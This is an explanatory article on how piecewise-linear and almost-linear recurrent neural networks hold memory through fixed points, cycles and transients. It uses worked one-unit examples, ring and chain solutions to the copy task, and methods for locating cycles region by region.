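# How piecewise-linear recurrent networks hold memory in cycles and transients

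## What is a piecewise-linear recurrent network, and what is a cycle in one?

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one element at a time. At each step it combines the new input with the hidden state from the previous step, a vector that holds the activity of the network's units, and passes the updated hidden state to the next step. In a piecewise-linear RNN, each unit's response follows a straight line on either side of a threshold, and the slope changes at the threshold. The most common such unit is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z), equal to z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The thresholds divide the space of possible hidden states into regions, and within each region the network follows a linear equation that can be solved completely.

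An RNN's only memory of past inputs is its hidden state, because its next state depends only on its current state and current input. A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, can instead directly access earlier inputs within a finite window. After the input to an RNN stops, its hidden state can drift, spiral or circle for a long time and still serve as a memory, as long as different pasts keep leading to different states.

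### Origins in neuroscience

In *A state space approach for piecewise-linear recurrent neural networks*, Durstewitz (2017) wanted to infer the equations behind recorded brain activity, in this case the firing of neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of rats. The rats were doing a delayed-alternation task, which requires remembering the last choice across a delay. In the model, a unit's value stood for a neuron's membrane potential, its threshold for the level at which the neuron fires, and the weights between units for synapses.

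Piecewise-linear activation functions made the statistics easier. They also let Durstewitz find every fixed point of a fitted model, meaning every state that the network maps to itself, by solving one set of linear equations per region. But a network with a ReLU on each of its M units has 2^M regions, and Durstewitz put the practical limit for an exhaustive check at roughly 30 units.

Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, reduced the number of linear regions without reducing the number of units, M, because a model often needs at least as many units as there are measured variables. Their almost-linear RNN (AL-RNN) applies a ReLU to only P of the M units and leaves the others linear, which lowers the number of regions from 2^M to 2^P. One ReLU was enough to reproduce the overall shape of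 the Rössler system, a standard chaotic system of three equations, and two were enough for the Lorenz system, a simplified model of atmospheric convection.

### The update equation

Brenner and Koppe (2026), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, moved the AL-RNN from reconstructing physical systems to tasks in which a network must take in a sequence and respond to it. Their update rule is

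zₜ = A zₜ₋₁ + W Φ∗(zₜ₋₁) + C sₜ + h

Here zₜ is the hidden state at step t, a list of M numbers, one per unit. The function Φ∗ leaves the first M − P of them unchanged and applies a ReLU to each of the last P, which belong to the piecewise-linear (PWL) units. The M × M matrix W holds the connection weights. Its entry in row i and column j is how strongly unit j, after Φ∗, feeds unit i. The matrix A is zero except for one diagonal entry per PWL unit, which lets the unit keep a share of its own previous value even when that value is negative and the ReLU outputs zero. The input at step t is sₜ, a list of K numbers, which the matrix C spreads over the units. The vector h is a constant bias.

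Brenner and Koppe compute the network's output by multiplying the hidden state by one more matrix, a linear readout. They kept the readout linear so that the network would have to solve the task through its recurrence rather than through a complex decoder.

When no input arrives, the term C sₜ drops out, leaving the network's autonomous dynamics, the way its state evolves on its own. Much of what follows concerns these dynamics because only they change the state during a silent delay.

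### Linear regions and bitcodes

A ReLU is a switch, and one can write it as such. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, replace the function with a diagonal matrix D, whose entry for a unit is 1 if the unit is positive and 0 if it is not. For the linear units of an AL-RNN the entry is always 1. Without input, the update then reads

zₜ = (A + W D) zₜ₋₁ + h

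and as long as no PWL unit changes sign, D is constant and a single matrix, A + W D, governs every step.

Brenner and Koppe illustrate this with a network of six units, four linear and two PWL. If we plot the value of one PWL unit against the value of the other, the two axes divide the plane into four quadrants, and each quadrant is a linear region. The four linear units add four more dimensions but no more regions. A two-digit bitcode names each region: 11 where both PWL units are positive, 10 or 01 where only one is, and 00 where neither is.

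A zero in D sets one column of W to zero, so the matrices of the four regions share the columns of the linear units and differ only in the last two. When a PWL unit goes negative, it stops affecting the other units and only carries a fraction of its own value to the next step. At the border, the unit's value is zero, so the zeroed column would have contributed nothing and the matrices on the two sides give the same next state. The network's map is therefore continuous, although its slope changes at the border.

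One PWL unit gives two regions, ten give 1,024, and fifty give more than 10¹⁵. Trained networks seem to visit only a few of the available regions. In a 20-unit AL-RNN with ten ReLUs, fitted to the Rössler system, Brenner and colleagues counted 45 regions in use, four of which covered 80 per cent of the data. Because each step falls in exactly one region, the sequence of bitcodes compactly records which linear rule the network applied at each step. Sometimes that sequence alone shows where a computation changes.

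This is the main reason such networks suit interpretation. A purely linear network is easy to analyse, but it cannot have several separate stable states, an isolated cycle or chaos. A network with smooth nonlinearities such as tanh can have all of these, but its effective matrix changes with every small movement of the state, so analysts have to approximate. A piecewise-linear network can have them too, and it also has exact formulas, region by region, for its fixed points, cycles and Jacobians, the matrices that translate a small change in one state into the change in the next.

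### How a hidden state moves

The hidden state can be treated as a point in M-dimensional space. Each step moves the point, and the sequence of positions it visits is its trajectory.

Inside one region, the eigenvalues of the region's matrix determine the trajectory. The matrix multiplies vectors along a particular direction by an eigenvalue λ, so after t steps the component along that direction has grown or shrunk by a factor of λᵗ. Eisenmann and colleagues write the trajectory as a sum of such terms (with an extra polynomial factor in degenerate cases) plus the accumulated effect of the bias. How long a component persists depends on the absolute value of its eigenvalue. After 200 steps, a component with an eigenvalue of 0.9 has shrunk to less than a billionth of its original size, while one with 0.99 has shrunk to about 13 per cent and one with 1.01 has grown sevenfold.

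Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which come in pairs. Each pair describes a plane in which the state rotates. At each step, the state's distance from the center is multiplied by the modulus, which is the eigenvalue's distance from zero, and the state turns by the eigenvalue's angle. With a modulus below 1 and an angle of 45 degrees, the state spirals inward, going round once every eight steps. With the same angle and a modulus of exactly 1, it stays at the same distance from the center and returns to its starting point every eight steps.

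All of this holds only until the state crosses a border. The interesting behaviour begins there, and a network with a single unit is enough to show it. Take M = P = 1, a self-connection of 0.5, a bias of 1 and some weight w on the ReLU:

zₜ = 0.5 zₜ₋₁ + w max(0, zₜ₋₁) + 1

When w is −1, negative states follow the rule 0.5z + 1 and positive states follow −0.5z + 1. A state that starts at −4 moves to −1, then to 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875, approaching two-thirds from alternate sides. Two-thirds is a fixed point because the rule for positive states maps it to itself, and it is stable because each step from a positive state halves the distance to it. In a larger network, a fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue of its region's matrix has a modulus below 1.

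The rule for negative states also has a fixed point, z = 2, which solves z = 0.5z + 1. But 2 is positive, so the rule does not apply there and no trajectory can come to rest at it. Such a fixed point is called virtual. According to *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), most fixed points in practice are virtual. They still affect the motion. While the state in the example is negative, it moves toward 2, which takes it across the border.

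The transient is the part of the trajectory before the state settles, here from −4 to near two-thirds. Textbooks often discard it, but it can be the part that matters for memory, because a network that must produce an output after 200 steps may have to do so long before its state has settled.

Changing w from −1 to −2 makes the rule for positive states −1.5z + 1. Its fixed point, 0.4, is repelling, because each step under this rule multiplies the state's distance from it by 1.5. From 0.5 the state moves to 0.25, 0.625, 0.0625, 0.906 and then −0.359, which is over the border. It then settles into alternating between 6/7 and −2/7. An orbit that returns exactly to its start after k steps is a k-cycle, so this is a 2-cycle, and its bitcode log is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Neither rule could sustain the cycle alone, but together they make it stable. A small deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 on the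 positive side and halves on the negative side, so each lap shrinks it to three-quarters of its size.

A limit cycle is an isolated closed orbit, meaning that no other closed orbits lie right beside it. The 2-cycle above is an example. In a linear region whose eigenvalue has modulus 1, the state can circle forever, but these orbits are not isolated, because every starting radius gives its own circle and a nudge moves the state permanently onto a neighbouring one. As Brenner and colleagues point out, linear dynamics cannot produce an isolated cycle within one region, so a stable limit cycle in a piecewise-linear network has to cross at least one border. Brenner and Koppe use "limit cycle" and "k-cycle" for the same orbit, which causes no confusion in a discrete-time network when the orbit closes exactly.

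The state's path need not close exactly. Suppose the state turns by one radian per step at a constant radius. Because π is irrational, no whole number of these turns adds up to a whole number of circles. The state repeatedly passes close to its starting point without ever hitting it, and over time its visits fill in the ring. This is called a quasi-periodic orbit, and a plot of a few hundred steps can look just like a cycle with a long period. Lyapunov exponents, which measure the average rate at which nearby states converge or separate, can help tell such motions apart.

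Slow points are places where the state moves very little per step without necessarily stopping. Many researchers search for them together with fixed points, and *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), a study of networks with a working-memory task, counts them as approximate fixed points. But a network can have a slow point without having a fixed point. One example is the one-unit network with a self-connection of 0.99, a ReLU weight of 0.02 and a bias of 0.001. Its two rules have fixed points at 0.1 and −0.1, but both are virtual, so the network itself has none. Near zero the state advances by only about a thousandth per step, and it takes about 140 steps to move from −0.1 to 0.1. A network could bridge a good part of a long delay this way without any attractor.

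An attractor is a fixed point, cycle or more complicated set that draws in the trajectories around it, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end up there. In the one-unit example with w = −2, the 2-cycle's basin is the whole line except 0.4 and the states that land exactly on it. A network with several attractors can store an item by letting the input push the state into one basin or another, where it stays.

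Neuroscientists have proposed a cognitive role for most of these objects, and the introduction to *Identifying nonlinear dynamical systems via generative recurrent neural networks* reviews the proposals. In these proposals, Hopfield's stored patterns and working memory are fixed points, and limit cycles are a basis for movement sequences. More recent proposals involve transients.

### The copy task

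To find out which of these a trained network uses, we need a task that cannot be done without memory, such as the copy task, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. The network receives a short random string of symbols, one per step, then a long run of blanks, then a cue, after which it must reproduce the string in order. *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) uses a string of ten symbols from an alphabet of eight, and *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks* (2016) follows the same layout. *Cheap Orthogonal Constraints in Neural Networks* (2019) lengthens the blank period to 2,000 steps.

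Brenner and Koppe chose a smaller string and a moderate delay, with sequences of eight symbols drawn from a set of four and 200 blank steps. A network with no memory can still learn to stay silent until the cue and then guess, which gets 25 per cent of the symbols right. The training set had 1,000 of the 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences, at most about 1.5 per cent. Memorizing the training examples would therefore help a network little on the 200 test sequences.

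Their accuracy figures count individual symbols, so they are higher than the share of whole sequences reproduced correctly would be. If a network gets 90 per cent of symbols right and its errors are independent, it reproduces only about 43 per cent of eight-symbol sequences without a mistake.

Because the delay has the same length on every trial, the hidden state's position at step 50 or step 120 doesn't matter, as long as the readout can distinguish all 65,536 sequences from the hidden state at the cue. A network with a single ReLU cannot store each sequence as a separate stable fixed point, because its two linear regions can hold at most two isolated fixed points. But Brenner and Koppe trained such a network to recall every test sequence perfectly, and when they ran it without input, it settled into a cycle of 100 steps.

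## How can a purely linear network remember a sequence, and where does it fail?

A network with no nonlinear unit at all can solve the copy task, provided its weights are exactly right. With P = 0 and no bias, the AL-RNN's update shrinks to

zₜ = W zₜ₋₁ + C sₜ

and, starting from a hidden state of zero, this unrolls into

zₜ = C sₜ + W C sₜ₋₁ + W² C sₜ₋₂ + …

Each symbol adds its own vector to the state, and every later step multiplies that vector by W. The contributions of different symbols add up without affecting one another. For the network to remember the sequence, repeated multiplication by W must not shrink the early contributions to nothing or inflate them, and a linear readout must still be able to tell the contributions apart at the end.

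Eigenvalues with a modulus close to 1 meet the first requirement. If no modulus exceeds 1, an old input's influence can only stay level or fall, as *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (2025) points out, whereas attention, the transformer's mechanism for looking back at earlier inputs, can raise it again.

Rotation addresses the second requirement. If W is the identity matrix, nothing fades, but the state is just the sum of the symbols' vectors, so AABB and BABA give the same state. The 65,536 possible strings in Brenner and Koppe's task would produce only 165 different sums. A complex pair of eigenvalues avoids this by rotating each symbol's vector a little further at every step, so the same symbol contributes a different vector depending on when it arrived.

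### An exact solution made of rotations

In *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks*, Henaff, Szlam and LeCun give a complete set of weights for the copy task. The string has length S, and the cue comes T steps after the string ends. Their W consists of d 2 × 2 rotations, plus one extra unit. Each rotation turns its plane by 2πl/(S + T) per step, where l is a random whole number between 1 and S + T. The planes turn at different speeds, but each makes a whole number of turns in S + T steps, so they all return to their starting positions together. W is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths and angles, and all its eigenvalues have modulus 1.

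Each symbol of the alphabet has a random vector of length 1 spread over the d planes, and the network adds that vector to its state when the symbol arrives. Blanks and the cue add nothing in these planes, so during the delay the state only rotates within each plane.

To read the memory, the network takes the dot product of the state with each symbol's original vector and picks the symbol with the highest score. The first symbol's vector returns to its original orientation S + T steps after the symbol arrived, and scores 1. At that point, the second symbol's vector is one step short of a full return and the third's is two steps short. Because the planes turn at unrelated speeds, these vectors are nearly perpendicular to the originals and score close to zero. The second symbol's vector returns one step later, so the network reads out the string in order, one symbol per step.

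The misaligned vectors leave some interference, with a squared size of roughly (S − 1)/d. For S = 10 symbols and d = 128 planes, that is about 0.07, so a typical stray score is 0.27, compared with 1 for the correct symbol. The formula does not depend on the delay T. When Henaff and his co-authors ran the hand-built network 500 times with 128 planes and T = 500, its success fell as the alphabet and the string grew, but they report no strong dependence on the delay.

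The extra unit makes the network output "blank" until the cue. It has a self-connection of 1, so it works as a counter. Every symbol adds −1/S to it, every blank adds −1, and the cue adds S + T + 1. The readout's score for "blank" is −(S + 1) times the counter. After the first symbol, this score is (S + 1)/S, slightly above the symbol's own score of 1, and it rises throughout the delay. The cue raises the counter to S + 1, and the S remaining blanks lower it only to 1, so the score for "blank" stays negative until the answer is complete.

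A random orthogonal matrix is close to this solution because its eigenvalues lie all around the unit circle, so training only has to move them slightly. In the experiments, linear networks of 80 units that started from a random orthogonal matrix learned the copy task almost immediately, while those that started from the identity never did. The result reversed on a task of adding two marked numbers from a long sequence, because the network has to hold a running total steady. *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) found a similar benefit from well-spread rotations. In a linear model with 128 state variables that had to return an input from 2,000 steps earlier, starting with evenly spaced phases worked better than starting with random ones.

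### A ring that comes back to where it started

A smaller example has no interference. It uses four rings of eight cells each, 32 units in total, with one ring for each of the symbols A, B, C and D. At every step, each cell's content moves to the next cell, and cell 8's moves to cell 1. When a symbol arrives, the input writes a 1 into cell 1 of that symbol's ring.

After eight symbols, the first is in cell 8 and the last is in cell 1. At each of the eight positions exactly one of the four rings holds a 1, so each of the 65,536 possible strings has its own arrangement. During the delay the rings only turn, and because 200 = 25 × 8, the arrangement after 200 blanks is the same as at the start of the delay. If the cue takes one step, the first symbol is in cell 2 at the first answer step, the second symbol is there at the next step, and so on. A readout that compares cell 2 across the four rings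 therefore outputs the string in order. One more unit, like the counter above, prevents this output during the delay.

Let R be the 8 × 8 matrix that shifts one ring by one cell. Eight shifts return every value to its original cell, so R⁸ = I, the identity. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then v = R⁸v = λ⁸v, so λ⁸ = 1. The solutions are the 8th roots of unity, eight points spaced 45 degrees apart on the unit circle, starting at 1. All eight are eigenvalues of R, with eigenvectors (1, λ⁻¹, λ⁻², …, λ⁻⁷), so the four rings together have each eigenvalue four times. Over the 200 blank steps, each ring is multiplied by R²⁰⁰ = (R⁸)²⁵ = I.

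The scheme also works when the delay is not a multiple of eight. After 203 blanks, the rings would be three cells further on, and the readout would use cell 5. But the delay must be the same on every trial, because a fixed readout always reads the same cell. Henaff and his co-authors also tested a version in which the cue arrives at an unpredictable time. They knew of no solution for a linear or simple recurrent network whose size stays bounded as the delay grows, and with delays of up to 100 steps none of their linear networks did better than guessing. The LSTM, a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps, did learn that version, though slowly.

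### How small errors add up

The ring works because its eigenvalues lie exactly on the unit circle at exactly the right angles, and training by gradient descent only gets them close. Suppose first that every eigenvalue has modulus 0.99, which leaves 13 per cent of each cell's content after 200 steps. The pattern keeps its shape, and a readout that picks the largest of four scores is still right, since 0.13 is greater than 0. The readout is also right with a modulus of 1.01, which makes the content grow 7.3-fold over the same 200 steps.

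If only the two eigenvalues at plus and minus 45 degrees in each ring have modulus 0.99, while the other six stay at 1, the error is smaller by any overall measure but does more harm. A 1 in a single cell is a sum of eight wave-like patterns, one per eigenvalue, which cancel everywhere except in that cell. When two of them weaken, they no longer cancel exactly, and part of the 1 appears elsewhere in the ring. For the string AACBBBCA, the scores for the first symbol are 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B, so the network outputs B.

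Errors in the angle are at least as bad. An error of 0.01 radian per step adds up to 2 radians, or about 115 degrees, over the delay. If the same pair of eigenvalues keeps its modulus but its angle drifts by this much, the correct symbol's score falls from 1 to 0.65, while a different symbol that fills four consecutive places elsewhere in the string can score 1.08.

In exact arithmetic, a trained linear readout can correct this distortion, because the constant delay makes it the same on every trial and W²⁰⁰ is still invertible. But the readout must multiply the faded patterns by 7.5, which amplifies any noise in them by the same factor.

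Uniform decay becomes harmful when there is noise. Suppose each step adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every unit. In the perfect ring, errors don't decay, and after 200 steps they add up to about 0.71, against a signal of 1. With a modulus of 0.99, the accumulated error is only 0.35, but the signal is down to 0.13, so the signal-to-noise ratio is almost four times worse. A modulus of 1.01 doubles the ratio, with a signal of 7.3 against an error of 2.6, because the signal grows for all 200 steps, while most of the noise enters later and grows for fewer. A trained network running on a computer has little noise beyond rounding error, but training and brains are both noisy.

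Too much growth also causes problems in training. Henaff and his co-authors found that activity in their linear networks often exploded when W began to stretch some direction by much more than a factor of 1, and they had to cap it. This sensitivity may partly explain why the linear networks that Brenner and Koppe trained on their copy task got only 58 per cent of the symbols right, although exact linear solutions exist. Some recent designs therefore build the required balance into the architecture. *Learning infinite context windows in recurrent architectures via spatial neural computing* (2026) argues that recurrent networks of any finite order eventually lose accuracy on the copy task as the delay grows, even if their order or state dimension is increased. It proposes a spatially organized network that stays robustly on the border between decay and growth.

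### Passing the signal along a chain

If growth helps against noise but cannot go on forever, a network might let a signal grow for a limited time and then drop it. Cutting one link in the ring has nearly this effect. Without the connection from cell 8 back to cell 1, the ring becomes a chain, or delay line, that passes each symbol along and loses it at the end. After eight steps the chain is empty whatever it held before, so all its eigenvalues are zero. It still carries a symbol perfectly for seven steps after the symbol arrives, although from the eigenvalues alone we would expect it to forget at once.

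Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, explain the difference through the eigenvectors. A matrix is normal if its eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another, and then its eigenvalues alone determine how signals can grow or decay. The ring's matrix is normal. A non-normal matrix, such as the chain's, can have the same eigenvalues as a normal one and behave the same in the long run, but its signals can grow before they decay.

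*Improved Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sequential Non-normal Dynamics* (Orhan and Pitkow, 2019) starts from a 2008 theoretical result by Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky. They analyzed how much information the current state of a linear network, with Gaussian noise added at every step, carries about an input from k steps ago. Summed over all k, this information is 1 for any normal recurrent matrix, regardless of the number of units N. For non-normal matrices it can reach N, and a chain that receives its input at the first unit and amplifies it along the way attains this bound.

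They then tested whether chains are a good initialization for training. Their networks had 100 units with a smooth variant of the ReLU, and the copy task lasted 500 steps in total. Of 462 training runs that began as chains, 46 reached less than half the loss of a network that guesses, whereas none of the 1,188 runs that began from identity or random orthogonal matrices did. A linear chain of 100 units holds an input for only 100 steps, so the successful networks must have changed their connections considerably during training.

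Orthogonal networks can still copy well. Orhan and Pitkow note that the 2015 unitary network, which is constrained to keep its eigenvalue moduli at 1 throughout training, comfortably learns the same task. Kerg and colleagues designed a network that holds its eigenvalues near the unit circle but can also learn non-normal connections. It learned nearly orthogonal matrices on tasks that suit orthogonal networks, and developed non-normal structure on tasks that also required computing with the inputs as they arrived.

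### Travelling waves and variable memories

The ring also has a history in neuroscience, where researchers have recorded waves of activity travelling across the cortex. In *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning*, Keller, Welling and colleagues (2023) proposed that such a wave can work as a register. Each input enters at one spot, and the wave carries it away before the next input can overwrite it. Their network arranges its units in several rings, and each unit receives connections only from its neighbours. At the start of training, the network shifts activity around each ring by exactly one unit per step.

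With six rings of 100 units, the network copied ten symbols almost without error across 480 blank steps. Keller and colleagues compared it with a network of 625 units whose starting weights were the identity matrix, which keeps activity in place. That network had more than 30 times as many trainable parameters but lost much of its accuracy beyond about ten steps. When they removed parts of their own design one at a time, the shifted starting weights mattered most. They also showed, on other sequence tasks, that networks with random starting weights can develop waves during training.

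Their equations include a wave speed, and setting it slightly below one cell per step shows how the ring's fragility affects a wave. If 1 per cent of each cell's content stays behind at every step, then after 200 steps the content is on average two cells behind where it should be and spread over several cells. The pattern that alternates from cell to cell has an eigenvalue of modulus 0.98, so it has shrunk to under 2 per cent of its original size, while the uniform pattern has not shrunk.

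Keller's group built the ring into their network. In *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023) looked for one in ordinary tanh networks after training. Their task was repeat copy, in which the network receives a string of vectors and must then output it repeatedly with no further input. They worked out a linear solution in which the hidden state contains one "variable memory" for each position in the string. Each memory is a set of directions that can hold any vector. At each step, the content of every memory moves to the one before it, and the content of the first moves to the last. The memories form the same kind of ring, but its cells are sets of directions in state space, and a single unit can take part in many of them.

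If a trained network uses this solution, its weight matrix should have eigenvalues at the same angles. For networks of 128 units trained without a weight penalty, the average discrepancy across 20 training runs was about 0.0005 radian. One network that learned strings of eight vectors with four numbers each had 32 eigenvalues almost on the unit circle, in eight groups of four spaced 45 degrees apart, which matches the spectrum of the 32-unit ring above. The hidden state looked like noise in the coordinates of individual units, but the stored string was clearly visible in the coordinates of the variable memories.

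Repeat copy requires an output with a period of eight, so a period of eight in the weights is less surprising than it would be on a task with a silent delay. The test also compared only the angles of the eigenvalues, while the networks differed from the linear solution in the moduli. With a different random initialization, many networks developed eigenvalues well outside the unit circle, and these networks usually kept producing the correct output for longer. In a linear network such eigenvalues would make the activity grow without bound, but tanh keeps every unit between −1 and 1, and Karuvally and colleagues suggest that this lets the network sustain a stable cycle over a range of connection strengths. When units were scarce, one network stored 80 bits in 63 persistent dimensions, which the linear account cannot explain.

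A follow-up, *Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann, 2024), recast the variable memories as waves. *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space* (2026) studied the non-normal connections in tanh networks that replay eight symbols. In a network with a dense orthogonal design, deleting one group of these connections left the replay nearly unchanged once certain other connections had been removed, but deleting other groups did affect accuracy. Finding a chain-like connection in a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the memory depends on it.

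### Linear against ReLU recurrence

*HadamRNN* (Foucault, Mamalet and Malgouyres, 2025) provides the most direct recent test of whether nonlinearity helps or harms this kind of memory. To make orthogonal networks small enough for cheap devices, it restricts the entries of the recurrent matrix to plus or minus one over the square root of the number of units, arranged so that the matrix is exactly orthogonal. Training can change this matrix only by flipping the signs of whole rows. The paper compares a version with linear recurrence, which applies a ReLU only when it reads out the state, with one that applies the ReLU to every unit at every step.

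The copy task had ten symbols and a delay of 1,000 steps. The linear version, with 128 units, reached a loss of 0.00000016, compared with 0.021 for guessing. The ReLU version never improved on guessing. An earlier design with twice as many units but only approximately orthogonal recurrent weights had a loss of 0.000017 with 8-bit weights and 0.0025 with 5-bit weights. Exact orthogonality apparently matters more here than weight precision.

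Foucault and colleagues explain this by tracing how a small change in one input affects the network's final state. With linear recurrence, each step rotates the change without altering its length, so the effect is the same size however long ago the input arrived. With ReLUs, each step also multiplies the change by the switching matrix D, which can shorten it but never lengthens it. They checked this on untrained networks over 200 steps, and found that a change to any input had the same size of effect on the final state in the linear network, while in the ReLU network changes to earlier inputs had smaller effects.

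*Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks* (2025) found the same tendency on a simpler task, returning the input from 30 steps earlier. Recall dropped to zero when the network passed from a linear to a nonlinear regime. The shift network in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) solved the copy task at lags of 100 and 250, where a standard and an orthogonal network failed, although the experimenters scaled the hidden state with sequence length.

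Keller's wave network remembers well even though its recurrence can use ReLUs, probably because the values in a shifting ring are never negative, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. A Hadamard matrix mixes every unit with every other, using plus and minus signs, and produces negative values at almost every step, which the ReLUs then set to zero. A ReLU damages the memory when it switches off a unit that holds part of the record. Foucault's group put a ReLU on all 128 units, so their result does not show what a single ReLU would do.

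## How are fixed points and cycles found when the network switches between linear regions?

A network with a single ReLU has two linear regions, and ordinary algebra can solve the fixed-point equation in each. A solution is a fixed point of the network only if it lies in the region whose equation produced it. The same calculation over several steps finds the cycles.

### Fixed points, one region at a time

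For a given bitcode, let W_masked be the matrix W with the outgoing weights of the inactive PWL units set to zero. The region's fixed point z* then satisfies z* = (A + W_masked) z* + h, or

(A + W_masked − I) z* = −h

Brenner and Koppe solve these M equations for a given bitcode with a standard numerical routine, then compare the signs of the PWL units in the solution z* with the bitcode. If they all match, z* is a real fixed point, and if any differs, it is virtual. The eigenvalues of A + W_masked determine whether z* is stable.

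If one of these eigenvalues is exactly 1, the equations have no unique solution. The region then contains either no fixed point or a continuous line of them, and Brenner and Koppe's procedure counts none. Eigenvalues close to 1 cause a milder problem, because a small change in them can move the fixed point a long way while hardly changing the behaviour over the delay. This is relevant here because Brenner and Koppe train their networks with a penalty that pulls the self-connections of half the units toward 1. For example, a linear unit with a bias of 0.001 has a fixed point at 1 if its self-connection is 0.999, at 2 if it is 0.9995, and at −2 if it is 1.0005, where the fixed point repels. Starting from zero, the unit reaches 0.18, 0.19 and 0.21 respectively after 200 steps.

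The one-unit network from the first section, with a ReLU weight of −2, is small enough to solve by hand:

z′ = 0.5z − 2 max(0, z) + 1

For bitcode 0, the mask removes the −2, so (0.5 − 1) z* = −1, which gives the virtual fixed point at z* = 2. For bitcode 1, the mask keeps it, so (−1.5 − 1) z* = −1, which gives the real, repelling fixed point at z* = 0.4.

### Cycles as fixed points of several steps

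After one lap of a k-cycle, the state is back where it started, so each point of the cycle is a fixed point of k steps taken together. To find it, we assume an order in which the cycle visits the regions and write J₁, J₂, …, Jₖ for their matrices A + W_masked. For two steps, z₂ = J₁z₁ + h and z₁ = J₂z₂ + h, and substituting the first equation into the second gives z₁ = J₂J₁z₁ + (J₂ + I) h. For k steps, the same substitution gives

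(I − Jₖ…J₁) z₁ = (I + Jₖ + JₖJₖ₋₁ + … + Jₖ…J₂) h

Solving this equation gives the first point, and applying the assumed rules in order gives the others. The cycle exists only if every point lies in the region assumed for it. Its stability depends on the eigenvalues of the product Jₖ…J₁, which describes how a small deviation changes over one full cycle.

For the one-unit network, the possibilities up to three steps are few enough to list.

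| Assumed bitcodes | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | virtual |
| 1 | 0.4 | real, repelling |
| 1, 0 | 6/7, −2/7 | real, stable |
| 1, 0, 0 | 14/11, −10/11, 6/11 | virtual, because the third point is positive |
| 1, 1, 0 | −6, 10, −14 | virtual, because the first point is negative |

Repeating one bitcode, as in 1, 1 or 0, 0, only gives the fixed points again. The network therefore has one 2-cycle and no 3-cycle.

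For the 2-cycle, the product of the slopes is 0.5 × (−1.5) = −0.75, so the contracting rule outweighs the expanding one over a lap, as shown in the first section. Each lap shrinks a deviation by a quarter and reverses its sign. From a start at 1, the state's positive values are 1, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.80, which approach 6/7 from alternate sides. Once the state has settled, its starting point affects only which of the two points it occupies on even steps.

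### When an n-cycle exists

Monfared and Durstewitz (2019), in *Existence of n-cycles and border-collision bifurcations in piecewise-linear continuous maps*, worked out when such cycles exist for any length. They considered a unit with slope a on the negative side, slope d on the positive side and a positive bias, and cycles that visit the positive side once and then spend n − 1 steps on the negative side. With a between 0 and 1, the cycle exists if

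d < −(1 + 1/a + 1/a² + … + 1/aⁿ⁻²)

and it is stable if also d > −1/aⁿ⁻¹. The first condition says that the jump to the negative side must be large enough for the state to need n − 1 steps to climb back. The second says that the product of the slopes over one lap, aⁿ⁻¹d, must stay above −1.

In the paper's numerical example, a is 0.4, d is −4 and the bias is 0.8. The unit cycles through 0.761, −2.244 and −0.098, and the cycle's multiplier is −0.64. As d rises, the third point moves toward the border at zero and reaches it at d = −3.5. Above that value, the 3-cycle no longer exists. This is a border-collision bifurcation, in which a cycle appears or disappears because one of its points hits the border between two regions. As d falls from −4, the cycle loses stability at d = −6.25, and the paper reports chaotic attractors made of six separate bands at d = −6.4 and three at d = −6.5.

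With a = 0.5, as in the network solved above, a stable 2-cycle needs d between −2 and −1, a 3-cycle needs d between −4 and −3, and a 4-cycle needs d between −8 and −7. In general, a stable n-cycle needs d between −2ⁿ⁻¹ and −(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1). The example, with d = −1.5, is in the middle of the 2-cycle range. When d is between −3 and −2, every negative state is followed by a positive one, so deviations grow on average. The state still stays between 1 + d and 1, but its motion is chaotic.

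Because of these windows, a single unit on its own would need a slope of about −6 × 10²⁹ to have a stable 100-cycle of this kind. Changing a does not help, because for long cycles the two conditions are compatible only when a is below about 0.5. If a network with one ReLU and ordinary weights settles into a 100-cycle, as Brenner and Koppe's did, the linear units must produce the long period, for example through a slow rotation.

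Monfared and Durstewitz extended their results to networks with many units, but only near one border and only if the other units do not feed back into the unit that switches. They consider this restriction mild because networks with some units shielded from the others had done well on memory tasks. The restriction excludes networks where a ReLU switches in response to a rotation in the linear units, so finding the fixed points and cycles of a trained network generally requires a numerical search.

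### Using virtual fixed points to search

An AL-RNN with 20 PWL units has more than a million regions, and a k-cycle could visit the regions of a network with P PWL units in about 2^(Pk) orders. Even with one PWL unit, there are about 10³⁰ orders for a 100-cycle. A stable cycle can be found without trying every order, by running the network until it settles, reading the bitcodes of one lap and solving the equations for that order alone. But this method never finds unstable cycles, and it can easily miss stable ones with small basins.

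Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, designed SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed Points) to see which fixed points and cycles appear or vanish when the loss jumps during training. The algorithm starts with a random sequence of k regions and solves for the cycle that would visit them in that order. If the solution is virtual, meaning its points don't all lie in the assumed regions, SCYFI solves again using the regions where they do lie. It repeats this until the assumed regions match the solution or it reaches a set number of attempts, then restarts from a new random sequence.

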